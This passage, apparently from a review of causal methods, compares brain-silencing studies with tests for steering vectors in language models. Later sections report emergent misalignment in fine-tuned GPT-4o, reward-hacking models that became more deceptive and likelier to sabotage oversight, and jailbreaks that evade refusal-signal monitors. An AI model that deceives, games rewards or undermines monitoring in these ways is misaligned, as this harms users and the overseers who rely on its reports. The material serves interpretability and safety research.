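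So a null result does not rule out a region, because the region may contribute to a choice in the normal brain even if the animal can soon manage without it. To rule it out, researchers would also have to silence the regions likely to substitute for it and examine the first trials separately from the rest.

### Movement signals across the mouse cortex

In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) compared the results of recording and silencing neural activity across most of the upper surface of the cortex. Mice saw a striped pattern on the left, the right, both sides or neither. They had to turn a wheel to bring the higher-contrast pattern to the centre, or keep the wheel still if there was no pattern. Just before a mouse turned the wheel, activity rose almost everywhere the researchers recorded, whichever way the mouse was about to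 turn it.

They then used light to silence 52 sites, one at a time. The table shows the share of neurons that responded to the pattern or predicted a movement, and how silencing affected trials with equal contrast on both sides. The recordings in the first row come from the primary visual area, but the silencing affected a wider area of visual cortex.

| Area | Neurons responding to the pattern | Neurons predicting a movement | Choices towards the opposite side when silenced | Share of trials with any movement when silenced |
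|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 25.2% | 2.8% | −35% | no change |
| Secondary motor cortex | 5.6% | 12.0% | −22% | no change |
| Primary motor cortex | – | 15.3% | no change | no change |
| Primary somatosensory cortex (touch) | – | 20.1% | no change | no change |

Silencing the areas with the most movement-related neurons had no detectable effect on whether the mouse moved, even when the silencing light was stronger. Silencing primary motor cortex did lower the wheel's top speed by about a fifth, so its activity may help to control the details of the movement. The activity may also be a copy of a command issued elsewhere, or relate to other movements such as whisking. Zatka-Haas and colleagues caution that silencing one site at a time would miss a signal spread over many areas, and that other areas may have compensated for the silenced one.

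For visual signals, correlation was a good guide to causal effect. Silencing a site biased the choice more when the site's activity more accurately revealed whether there was a pattern on the opposite side. Brief pulses of light to visual cortex stopped affecting performance about 130 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, and pulses to secondary motor cortex stopped affecting it after about 174 milliseconds. These times were close to when each area carried the most information about the pattern.

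The researchers could even predict the effects of silencing from recordings. They modelled the evidence for turning left as a weighted sum of activity in four places:

Z = a + w₁·V_right + w₂·V_left + w₃·M_right + w₄·M_left

V is activity in the visual cortex of each hemisphere, M is activity in secondary motor cortex, and a is a constant. The probability of turning left divided by the probability of keeping still is e^Z, and a matching formula covers right turns. In the fitted model, the visual weight w₁ was positive and w₂ was negative, so activity in each visual cortex made turns towards the opposite side more likely and turns towards its own side less likely. Both motor weights were positive.

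To predict the effect of silencing an area, the researchers set its activity to zero in the model. Without the right visual cortex, the evidence for a correct left turn falls and that for a mistaken right turn rises, so the mouse should make more wrong turns. Without the right secondary motor cortex, the evidence for both turns falls, so the mouse should mostly fail to respond. The researchers had fitted the model's weights to imaging data alone, and when they silenced these areas, the mice behaved much as the model predicted.

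Recordings alone cannot guarantee such a prediction, as Guo and colleagues' theorem shows for language models, but this experiment had two advantages. First, the contrast on each side varied independently, so on many recorded trials one visual cortex was active and the other was fairly quiet. Silencing one side therefore created a state fairly similar to some the researchers had already observed. Second, they had used silencing to decide which areas to include in the model. A model fitted to every area might have given a large weight to movement signals that don't influence the choice.

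### Several sources in the same place

A brain area can contain both causal and non-causal choice signals. Hou and colleagues tried to separate them using local field potentials, the combined voltage changes an electrode picks up from many cells. Field potentials partly reflect signals arriving from elsewhere, so they continue when the area's own neurons stop firing. The researchers reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that judged motion, with electrodes in MT, and two that judged shapes, with electrodes in V4. They calculated choice probability from the strength of the field potential at different frequencies, before and after muscimol silenced the local neurons.

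| Frequency of the signal | MT before | MT silenced | V4 before | V4 silenced | Both before | Both silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.532 | 0.503 | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.524 | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The choice signal in high gamma vanished with the spikes, while the one in low gamma hardly changed. All the values are small; by the formula above, 0.521 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 with the decision. But the drop in high gamma was significant in both areas, and the signal in low gamma stayed significantly above 0.5.

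The low-gamma result is easier to interpret because neurons that don't fire cannot send anything to the rest of the brain, so any choice signal left in the area cannot be affecting the choice from there. It may be feedback from the decision, or variation shared with other areas that do affect the choice. The high-gamma result is consistent with a causal role but does not establish one. High gamma closely follows local spiking, so its choice signal would also disappear if those spikes had only been responding to feedback. The best evidence that MT and V4 contribute to the choice is that silencing them made the monkeys worse at their tasks.

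Slower signals, between 5 and 30 Hz, seem to share a cause with the choices they predict. In three of the four monkeys, choice probability before the stimulus appeared was higher after an unrewarded trial than after a rewarded one. In one monkey, it was 0.524 compared with 0.485. A signal recorded before the stimulus cannot contain evidence from it, so the outcome of the last trial probably affected both the monkey's brain activity and its next choice.

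Researchers have often tried to separate the sources by timing, assuming that feedback arrives later than signals from the eye. That would not have worked here, because the choice signals appeared between about 101 and 116 milliseconds after the stimulus in all three frequency ranges, with no reliable difference in timing between the ranges.

### When silencing one area disables another

Silencing a brain area can also make it look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing motor cortex with muscimol badly disrupted the movement, which would normally suggest that motor cortex produces it. But earlier work had shown that rats could still perform the sequence after permanently losing motor cortex. The researchers confirmed this in one rat whose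 performance the drug had disrupted. Ten days after they surgically destroyed the area, the rat's movements were normal.

Otchy and colleagues found the same pattern in zebra finches, where they could trace the cause. A brain area called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which generates the timing of the bird's song. When they silenced Nif with muscimol, adult birds produced something like the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption did not come from the drug leaking into HVC. Yet birds whose Nif had been permanently destroyed sang almost normally when they started singing again two days later. They had not practised during those two days, so they could not have relearned the song.

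To see what happened during those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost most of the area, HVC activity dropped at once and then recovered over several hours. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day. So losing Nif had temporarily disabled HVC, even though HVC did not need Nif's information to produce the song.

Otchy and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation where HVC is a chain of neurons, each setting off the next. Suppose a neuron fires if its input reaches 1, and it receives 0.8 from the previous neuron and 0.3 from Nif. Without Nif, the input falls to 0.8 and the chain stops. If inactive neurons gradually become more excitable, so that the threshold drops to 0.75, the chain runs again without Nif. The simulation also predicted that songs would at first be slower and more likely to break off early,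 which matched the recordings. But other kinds of recovery could produce a similar pattern, and nobody knew the circuit in the rats well enough to test the explanation there.

The researchers call an area's role permissive if the behaviour needs its activity but not any information from it, and instructive if the area supplies information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif's role in adult song appears to be permissive. Silencing Nif disrupts the song, but this does not show what Nif computes, and the same is true whenever silencing an area disrupts a behaviour. Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised that temporary and permanent interventions had different effects, because the brain works on several timescales.

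Recovery after permanent damage is also an imperfect test. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches whose song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in HVC. The song eventually returned to nearly its original form, but some HVC activity remained abnormal, so the recovered birds may have been producing the song in a somewhat different way.

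### Which problems a language model shares

A researcher who ablates part of a language model knows exactly what the edit removed, and can run the same prompt with and without it. The weights stay fixed, so the model cannot slowly recover between runs as the monkeys and finches did. Redundancy is still a problem, as self-repair shows, and so are off-target effects. A later layer may depend on the usual level of a component's output, much as HVC depends on Nif. Setting that output to zero could then disable the layer even if the component carries no relevant information, which is another reason to replace the output with its average instead.

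The three explanations for choice probability also apply to probes, with some differences. Until a model samples its first word, identical prompts give essentially identical activations, so there is no trial-to-trial variation to study. Probes therefore have to compare different prompts, which brings back the common causes that neuroscientists remove by keeping the stimulus the same. Feedback is easier to avoid. Within one token, a later layer cannot affect an earlier one, but every layer can respond to words the model has already written. A probe for a decision should therefore read activations from before the model starts to state the decision.

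## Tests for choosing a control target

A search for control targets usually produces more candidates than anyone can study properly. Output scores and intervention attribution can shorten the list, but both only estimate how an edit changes the probability of particular words or texts, so a developer has to choose among the remaining candidates by steering the model and observing what it does. Seven tests help with this, though each can pass a bad candidate or reject a good one.

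### What makes one cause a better handle than another

Philosophers have long described causes as things we can manipulate to change their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading predicts storms because air pressure affects both. Moving the dial by hand doesn't cause a storm. Similarly, a probe's reading can predict a behaviour even if the representation it measures doesn't cause that behaviour.

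The philosopher James Woodward developed an influential version of this idea. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he holds that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y in a regular way, without also affecting Y by a route that bypasses X. If patients recover only because taking a pill encourages them, the drug in the pill did not cause their recovery. Steering experiments can have the same flaw. Suppose a refusal vector also shortens replies, and the judge tends to count short replies as refusals. The measured refusal rate could then rise even if the model refuses no more often.

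Almost any large edit meets this minimal standard, because an edit that turns replies into nonsense also changes how often the model refuses. In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) argues that causal claims can meet the standard and still differ in stability and proportionality. His account also includes a third property, specificity.

A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* discusses a woman whose genes affect her literacy only because her society is racist. A steering vector is similarly unstable if it raises refusals for single questions in English but has no effect in long conversations or in French.

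A cause can be specific in two senses. The first is that it has few effects besides the intended one, so a refusal vector that also lowers accuracy in maths is not very specific. The second is that different values of the cause produce different values of the effect. A vector lacks this kind of specificity if it leaves replies unchanged up to some strength and makes the model refuse every request above that strength.

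Proportionality concerns how broadly one describes the cause. Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* credits the idea to the philosopher Stephen Yablo, and Woodward's reply discusses the much-discussed example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, "the target was scarlet" is too narrow an explanation, because any other red would have worked. Similarly, if a model refuses all kinds of harmful requests, a direction built from requests about bombs may work for bombs but miss poisons. A direction for anything unpleasant would be too broad, and might make the model refuse to help with a funeral speech.

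Woodward also excludes manipulations whose effect depends on how one carries them out. "Raising the probe's score" is often such a manipulation. In the earlier example with two numbers, raising h₁ alone increases the probe's score as much as raising both numbers does, but raising h₁ alone changes the output by k, while raising both changes it by 2. A claim about steering therefore has to specify the edit as well as the score.

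### Size, sign and random pushes

A good candidate should work with pushes of a size that the model meets in ordinary use. Let σ be the standard deviation of the activations' projections onto the direction over ordinary prompts. If a push of length α changes the rate of a behaviour by Δ, then

effect per unit of natural variation = Δ / (α/σ)

Measuring a direction's effect per standard deviation of push screens out candidates that work only because the push is very large. Suppose two directions each raise a rate by 20 percentage points. The first has σ = 2 and needs a push of 4, or 2 standard deviations, so its effect is 10 points per standard deviation. The second has σ = 1.5 and needs a push of 60, or 40 standard deviations, so its effect is only 0.5 points per standard deviation.

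The result depends on the prompts used to estimate σ. If all of them are harmless, projections onto a harmfulness direction will hardly vary, and even the shift from a harmful prompt will look enormous. A threshold in later layers can also hide the effect of small pushes. Some useful edits are also large by this measure, as in the MoRFI experiments on factual questions, so a low score justifies more testing, not immediate rejection.

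The second test applies the vector at several strengths in both directions. If adding the vector makes the model more cautious, subtracting it should make the model less cautious, and intermediate strengths should have intermediate effects. This rules out edits that merely disturb the model, such as the one that raised Gemma's wagers at both +50 and −50. But a model that already refuses 99% of harmful requests has almost no room to refuse more, and a feature that is already off cannot go lower. The test can therefore reject a good candidate unless some prompts leave room for change in both directions.

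It helps to report how the effect changes with steering strength. Hitchcock discusses a hook that holds up to 20 pounds and a picture that falls because it weighs 32. Citing the exact weight as the cause misleads no one if we also give the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. Likewise, a developer learns little from "strength 8 worked" without knowing the range of strengths that have the same effect.

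The third test compares the candidate with random directions of the same length at the same layer and token positions. If the candidate is no different from n random directions, the chance that it has the largest effect is 1/(n + 1), or 1% for 99 random directions. This holds only if the researcher treats every direction the same way, so someone who tried the candidate at 20 layers and kept the best result has to do the same for each random direction.

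Random directions are easy to beat, however, because adding one often has little effect on a model's output unless the added vector is quite large. A direction that only makes text more formal might beat all 99 random directions. Difference-of-means directions for unrelated concepts are harder to beat, and so are those computed after shuffling the labels.

### Side effects and the intervention benchmark

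In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that measures both whether an intervention succeeds and how much it damages the model's replies. They chose ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts that could plausibly lead to any of them. They steered four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and counted an intervention as successful if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B rated each reply for coherence, which covered grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the steered model.

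They measured the size of an edit as

‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation. This allows comparisons between methods with different units of strength, but it doesn't replace the comparison with natural variation. If an activation has length 100 and its projections onto a direction have a standard deviation of 0.5, a push of 10 is only 10% of the activation but 20 standard deviations.

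As the edit grows, success rises and then levels off, while coherence falls. Plotting coherence against success shows how much coherence each method loses at a given success rate. Directions from the logit lens reached a success rate of about 50% before coherence fell more than one point below normal. The tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer, reached about 60%. SAE features, probes and differences of means generally did worse. The probes steered poorly even though they detected all ten topics with 100% accuracy. Prompting did better than every form of steering.

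The success measure favours the two lenses because it counts words, and the lenses' directions come from the weights that produce words. It also counts some useless replies as successes. For example, one steered model gave its favourite song as the word "Yoga" repeated many times, by a band with much the same name. Only the coherence score of 3 indicates that this reply is useless.

For more complex targets (religious language, gendered language and French), no steering method worked consistently across models, and prompting again generally did better. One steered model generated the claim that the piano is a "Christian Muslim". That sentence is grammatical, so a grammar test alone would not detect the damage. Even a good coherence score doesn't rule out other problems, so a developer also needs to test factual accuracy, reasoning and any behaviour close to the target, such as refusal of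 harmless requests when the target is refusal of harmful ones.

Side effects are sometimes useful. If one direction reduced flattery, false claims and threats together, a developer might prefer it to three separate ones. But a direction with broad effects can go wrong in more ways, and the developer has to test for each of them.

### Adding and removing

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the behaviour normally depends on it. The two tests can give different results, because adding a large amount of a direction can move an activation past a threshold even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. Removing the direction helps to identify such cases.

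In 2026, an independent researcher proposed removal as a standard check on probe directions. In experiments on refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), adding or subtracting the directions changed behaviour in the expected way, with larger pushes having larger effects. The table shows the results of instead removing each direction's projection from the activations.

| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic-regression probe |
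|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Behaviour fell | Behaviour fell |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Behaviour rose by 3 points | Behaviour fell |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Behaviour fell | No clear effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

The checkpoints are versions of the model trained differently. The researcher attributes the failures to confounds. For example, if refused prompts tend to be more formal, the difference of means contains some formality. When formality dominates that difference, removing the direction mostly erases formality and leaves the refusal signal in place.

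Under the proposed decision rule, the researcher computes an ordinary difference of means, then a second one after removing the largest direction of variation within each class. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.80, the researcher selects the ordinary version, and otherwise the corrected one. The researcher then removes the selected direction at every token and computes a 95% confidence interval for the change in the behaviour's rate. The direction passes only if the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero.

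For Gemma, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.54, and switching to the corrected one changed the 3-point rise in refusals to a 17-point fall. Across 22 test cases from four model families, the rule identified all 17 directions that worked and rejected the other five. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the researcher chose the threshold of 0.80 using the same cases, although any threshold from 0.55 to 0.92 would have given the same decisions. Nobody yet knows whether 0.80 would work for other behaviours. The data also need clarification, because the researcher reports detection scores of at least 0.91 for every direction but lists 0.49, which is no better than chance, for Mistral's difference of means.

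When a direction fails, the researcher can conclude only that this direction does not suppress the behaviour, because another linear direction at the same layer may work. For sycophancy in Llama 3, the probe's direction failed but the difference-of-means direction worked.

Removal is too strict a test if the aim is control, though the researcher also argues that only removal can prove that a direction is a causal handle. Some SAE features in Bal's toy network worked for steering even though ablating them did nothing. Other components can also compensate for a missing signal, as other brain areas can when one is silenced. Even when removal changes behaviour, the result can mislead, because the removal may simply have disabled a later layer.

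Removing a direction can change many replies without changing the average. Suppose it turns 10% of replies from refusals into compliance and another 10% from compliance into refusals. The average change is zero, although the direction mattered for a fifth of the prompts. Joshi and colleagues point out that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt. Researchers can run the same prompt through a language model with and without the direction, but they still have to decide what to hold fixed. If later layers can respond freely, the test measures how much the behaviour depends on the direction after those layers compensate, whereas freezing them measures the direction's direct contribution.

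### New prompts and tasks

Researchers test transfer by fixing the direction and strength, then measuring the effect on prompts that weren't used to choose either. Dividing the new effect by the original one gives a rough measure of stability. The test rules out candidates that depend on coincidental features of the original prompts, such as a phrase that appears in every harmful example. Joshi and colleagues list several such failures from earlier work. Edits to a model's stored facts reverted when the question was rephrased, steering vectors had the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs, and probes failed on new kinds of text.

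New prompts from the same source are a weak test because they may share the same incidental features. A better test would vary the wording, subject, language and conversation length separately, so that a failure can be traced to one change. But a failure may only mean that the new prompts need a different steering strength. Steering adds the same amount to every activation, so if two prompts start with projections of 1 and 5, adding 2 raises them to 3 and 7. If the behaviour changes at 4, steering is too weak to change it on the first prompt and unnecessary on the second.

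### Comparing steering with a real change in the input

The last test is whether steering has the same effect as changing the variable in the world that the model perceives. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines steerability by this test. The paper studies vision-language-action models, which use camera images and written instructions to control a robot.

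Suppose a robot has to pick up a red mug, and a linear probe with weights w reads the mug's height from the model's activations. In the real scene the height is ζ. In a changed scene, identical except that the mug is higher, it is ζ′. The researchers keep the original scene and edit the activation z:

z̃ = z + (ζ′ − ζ) w / ‖w‖²

Dividing by ‖w‖² makes the probe's reading rise by exactly ζ′ − ζ. They then compare the robot's actions after this edit with its actions in the changed scene. The steerability risk is the average distance between the two over many scenes:

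R = average of d(actions after steering, actions after the real change)

A low risk means the robot reaches for the mug as if it were higher. Requiring a low risk rules out edits that produce a similar-looking result in the wrong way, such as by making the robot raise its arm wherever the mug is.

The definition differs from two ideas that Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) adapted from control theory in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. In control theory, a system is observable if its outputs determine its internal state, and controllable if its inputs can drive that state to any value. Buurmeijer and colleagues call a robot model's feature observable at a layer if a single function recovers the feature's value from the activations for every input. They call it controllable to a target set if a single edit rule brings the robot's behaviour into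 that set for every input. They note that a feature can have either property without the other.

Controllability only requires edits to keep behaviour within a target range, even if the edited model doesn't behave as it would after a real change. If the target is a height between 50 and 70 centimetres, any edit rule that keeps the robot's hand in that range succeeds. Buurmeijer and colleagues make the smallest edit that brings a linear probe's reading into the range. If the probe reads 40, they raise the reading to 50, and if it reads 60, they do nothing. They can only tell whether this works by observing the robot's behaviour. In their tests on π0.5, in simulation and on a physical robot, such edits kept behaviour within the chosen limits more often while the robot still performed its tasks.

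Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to steer a different feature of the same model, the robot's progress through a task. A probe at the first layer predicted progress very accurately (R² = 0.95). They steered the model to raise the probe's reading by 0.2, which corresponds to being a fifth of the task further along. Probes at later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's actions did not change to match those from the later stage.

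They conclude that progress is not steerable, but they tested only one direction, at one layer and one strength. The direction was also a poor choice. The first-layer probe gave almost the same reading when they changed the instruction from one fruit to another, so it seems to have tracked the scene rather than the task. A probe they trained at layer 10 did respond to the instruction, although it was much less accurate (R² = 0.33), and they did not report steering with it.

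The steerability risk has a weakness as a score. If the real change barely affects the model's actions, an edit that does nothing gets a low risk. One can correct for this by measuring how much of the gap the edit closes:

share of gap closed = 1 − d(steered, real change) / d(unsteered, real change)

An edit scores 0 if it does nothing and 1 if it perfectly matches the effect of changing the prompt. This comparison is harder for traits such as honesty, because no single prompt change makes a model more honest without altering anything else. A developer may also want behaviour that no prompt produces reliably, in which case matching a prompt is the wrong goal.

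### Whether control requires a represented variable

Suppose adding a vector makes a model more honest, and the effect grows with the vector's strength. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence of a control handle, but say it doesn't show that the model represents honesty. For that, the vector would have to correspond to a variable the model itself uses to produce its answers. The vector may mix several concepts or rely on a shortcut that exists only on the tested prompts, and other vectors may work equally well. Evidence that the model represents honesty would include transfer to other kinds of text, effects confined to a small part of the activation, and edits that combine with the rest of the computation as the supposed variable should.

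Bhalla and colleagues found that SAE features and logit lens directions for the same topic were nearly perpendicular, even when both made the model write about that topic. At least one of them therefore can't be the model's only direction for it.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and several roles may fit the same result. For example, a neuron that supports the answer only after an ablation could be a backup or a counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues distinguished the two by weakening the signal in steps. More generally, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what the component is supposed to do, then predicting where and when an edit should have effects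 and what it should leave unchanged.

A developer can control a behaviour without knowing any of this. Doctors can show in a trial that a drug works before anyone understands why, and prompting controls models well without any claim about internal variables. Even Joshi and colleagues think steering may need less than other uses of interpretability. It may be enough to identify a group of dimensions that together carry several related concepts, whereas editing a single stored fact requires separating the individual elements.

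An edit that works through a dormant pathway may have quite different effects in situations nobody has tested, which is a reason to require evidence that the model normally uses the vector. Knowing the vector's role would help a developer predict these effects, which matters most when failures are rare or an attacker is looking for them. But even this evidence would not guarantee control, because a model can use a variable and still compensate when someone changes it.

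For most purposes, a developer who wants to control a model needs good tests of the edit but doesn't need to prove that the model represents a particular variable. A developer who wants to rely on an edit against new jailbreaks has a much stronger reason to investigate the mechanism, because no set of test prompts can cover them all.

### A scorecard for an invented candidate

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer wants a model to correct users' mistakes more often. At layer 16, the developer takes the mean activation on prompts where the model corrects a false claim and subtracts the mean on prompts where it goes along with one. On 500 new prompts that each contain a false claim, the unsteered model corrects 40% of the claims. The model always picks the most likely next token, so repeated runs on a prompt give the same reply. The developer chooses to push activations two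 standard deviations along this difference.

| Test | Invented result | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per unit of natural variation | Corrections rise from 40% to 58%, or 9 points per standard deviation | Good |
| Graded response and reversal | 25%, 33%, 40%, 49% and 58% at −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 standard deviations | Good |
| Random directions | +18 points, compared with at most +5 for 99 random directions and +9 for ten unrelated differences of means | Good |
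| Side effects | General knowledge falls from 71% to 70%, but wrong "corrections" of true claims rise from 3% to 11% | Poor |
| Adding | The same 18-point rise | Good |
| Removing | Corrections fall by 3 points (95% interval: a fall of 9 to a rise of 3) | Inconclusive |
| Transfer | +17 points on rephrased prompts, +6 when the user has already repeated the claim several times | Mixed |
| Agreement with a real change | Closes one third of the gap | Weak |

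For the last test, the developer changes the prompts so that a stranger makes the false claim instead of the user. The model then corrects 62% of the claims, close to the 58% it corrects under steering, but often on different prompts. Without steering, the model's decision whether to correct a claim differs between the original and changed prompts in 30% of cases. Steering the model on the original prompts reduces this to 20%, which closes one third of the gap (1 − 20/30). Steering apparently does something other than reduce the model's deference to the user.

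The result for true claims matters more. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claims that users make are false. Steering raises the correction rate on those claims by 18 points, which adds 18 useful corrections. It also raises the rate of wrong corrections on the 900 true claims by 8 points, which adds 72 mistakes. The developer should reject the candidate for general use, despite its good results on the first three tests.

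In a fact-checking tool where half the claims are false, the same edit would add 90 useful corrections and 40 mistakes per 1,000 claims. That might be acceptable if the mistakes are easy to catch and prompting the model to check each claim doesn't work better.

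## How steering of safety-relevant traits measures up

Researchers have steered models towards or away from refusal, flattery, malice and several other traits that matter for safety. The published results for each trait are less complete than the invented scorecard above. They usually show that an edit changes the behaviour, often in both directions, but much of what else the edit changes remains unknown.

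### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that chat models encode the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along separate directions. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made a model treat harmless requests as harmful. The refusal direction made it decline more often but largely left its judgement of whether requests were harmful unchanged.

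A steering direction can increase refusals by making the model judge requests as more harmful, or only by making it more likely to decline. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of direction by counting refusals. They can do so by asking the model whether a request would cause harm, because only the first kind should change its answer.

Steering the refusal direction controls behaviour more directly than steering the harmfulness direction, since refusal lies closer to the behaviour. But neither makes a model better at deciding what to refuse. Suppose a model refuses whenever its harmfulness reading exceeds 5, and the reading is 4 for a disguised dangerous request and 4.5 for a harmless question about a crime novel. Adding 1.1 to every reading makes the model refuse both. No constant can make it refuse only the dangerous request, because the harmless question has the higher reading.

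Harmfulness looks like a better variable to monitor than refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without reversing the model's internal representation of the request as harmful. A monitor that reads this representation could still flag those jailbreaks, which a monitor of the refusal signal would miss.

Refusal has the longest test record of any target here. In the experiments described earlier, researchers both increased and decreased it, and steering also worked on new questions about invented things. However, removing the refusal direction worked in only some models.

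### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to control character traits such as malice and sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automatic procedure uses the description to collect activations with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between their means. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses it. Developers can also monitor the projection of the model's activations onto the vector to see whether a trait is emerging.

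Suppression is useful because fine-tuning can give a model traits that nobody intended. In the experiments described earlier, removing a difference-of-means direction made Llama 3 less sycophantic. But Chen and colleagues reported that subtracting a vector while the model runs can lower its general ability, so a lower sycophancy score is not enough to recommend the edit.

Later work applied the same procedure to the Big Five, a standard psychological model of personality. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of the five scales, and found that combining them controlled several traits at once. If this held generally, a developer could build a personality by adding vectors.

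Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a reason to test each combination of vectors. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered a model well for one task, but their sum steered it for an unrelated task. Another trained vector steered for four different tasks at four different strengths. A developer who tested such a vector at one strength would not know what it did at the others.

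Hewitt deliberately constructed these vectors, so they aren't evidence of how often persona vectors behave this way. But they show that we can't infer a vector's effect at one strength from a graded response at lower strengths. If a vector makes a model slightly kinder at strength 1 and much kinder at strength 2, it may still do something else entirely at strength 3, and we would have to test it at that strength to find out.

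Effects also vary from one prompt to another. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the same steering vector had very different effects on different inputs and that, for some concepts, it often pushed the behaviour the wrong way. An average can hide this. If a vector raises a model's honesty score by 3 points on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the other half, the average is still a gain of 1 point. Studies of steering should therefore report the share of prompts on which the behaviour moves in the wrong direction, as well as the mean effect.

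### The toxic persona

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on wrong car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme. They scored models on 44 prompts by counting replies that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

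To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer. They ranked the features by how much their average activation on the 44 prompts rose after bad fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one at a fixed strength. They then adjusted the strength for the most promising features so that at most 10% of replies were incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

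The "toxic persona" feature gave the strongest control but ranked only tenth by rise in activation, so choosing the top-ranked feature would have meant weaker control. The ranking was still useful because it cut 2.1 million candidates to few enough for the researchers to test individually by steering.

Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models misaligned by bad data. The subtraction test used those models because the original had little misalignment to remove. All ten features could both cause and suppress misalignment, and they worked across several misaligned models.

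Some evidence for the persona label doesn't depend on the SAE. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for wrong advice or insecure code. These models sometimes wrote in their chains of thought that they were playing another character, such as a "bad boy", and did so on many more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

The size of the steering effect is less certain. Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to rank the features, select them and measure their effects, so the scores of the best ten of 1,000 candidates will be partly due to luck on those prompts. This objection applies less to the successful suppression in other models. The limit on incoherence is also too loose for a product, since it allows up to one garbled reply in ten.

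A model with a lower misalignment score may still have other problems. Wang and colleagues trained models on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a coding task is graded. The models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, although they did not become broadly misaligned by this measure. Steering with a feature chosen for its effect on malicious replies might not reduce either behaviour.

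Further training was a strong alternative to steering. Fine-tuning on 200 benign examples, which did not have to concern ethics or safety, completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. A developer who can retrain the model would probably prefer that to subtracting a vector at every token of every reply. The feature could still help detect misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that its activity distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before the problem appeared in sampled replies.

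### The Assistant and its personas

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can give them another character to play. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 3 4B for features that distinguish this default Assistant from assigned personas and from characters in stories. The four personas were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. They identified 529 features across three layers from 42,500 samples, and 15 of these features made other speakers more like the Assistant.

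The effects of steering became narrower at deeper layers. At layer 9, steering with some features made the model stop playing its character and comment on how it would play one. At layer 17, features added habits of the Assistant, such as comforting the user or offering help, but the persona kept its identity. At layer 22, one feature introduced the idea that the speaker was Gemma, a language model made by Google.

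Danilov and colleagues steered each feature in both directions because, in a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed a behaviour they already knew it was tied to. They say the likely reasons are that an SAE may split one representation among several features, so the others remain after an ablation, and that the model may recover the same information from another token.

Subtracting a feature's direction differs from ablating the feature. If a feature peaks at 100 and has a strength of 60 at some token, ablation subtracts 60, leaving zero. Danilov and colleagues subtracted twice the peak, which in this example would be 200, leaving −140, a strength that the SAE's encoder can never produce. This explains why their method finds effects that ablation misses, but it also means the model may be responding to an unnatural activation.

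Unexpectedly, some features made text more vivid and literary when amplified, and brought back the Assistant persona when suppressed. Most of these features were almost inactive when the model was speaking as the Assistant, so a study of only the Assistant's replies would have missed them.

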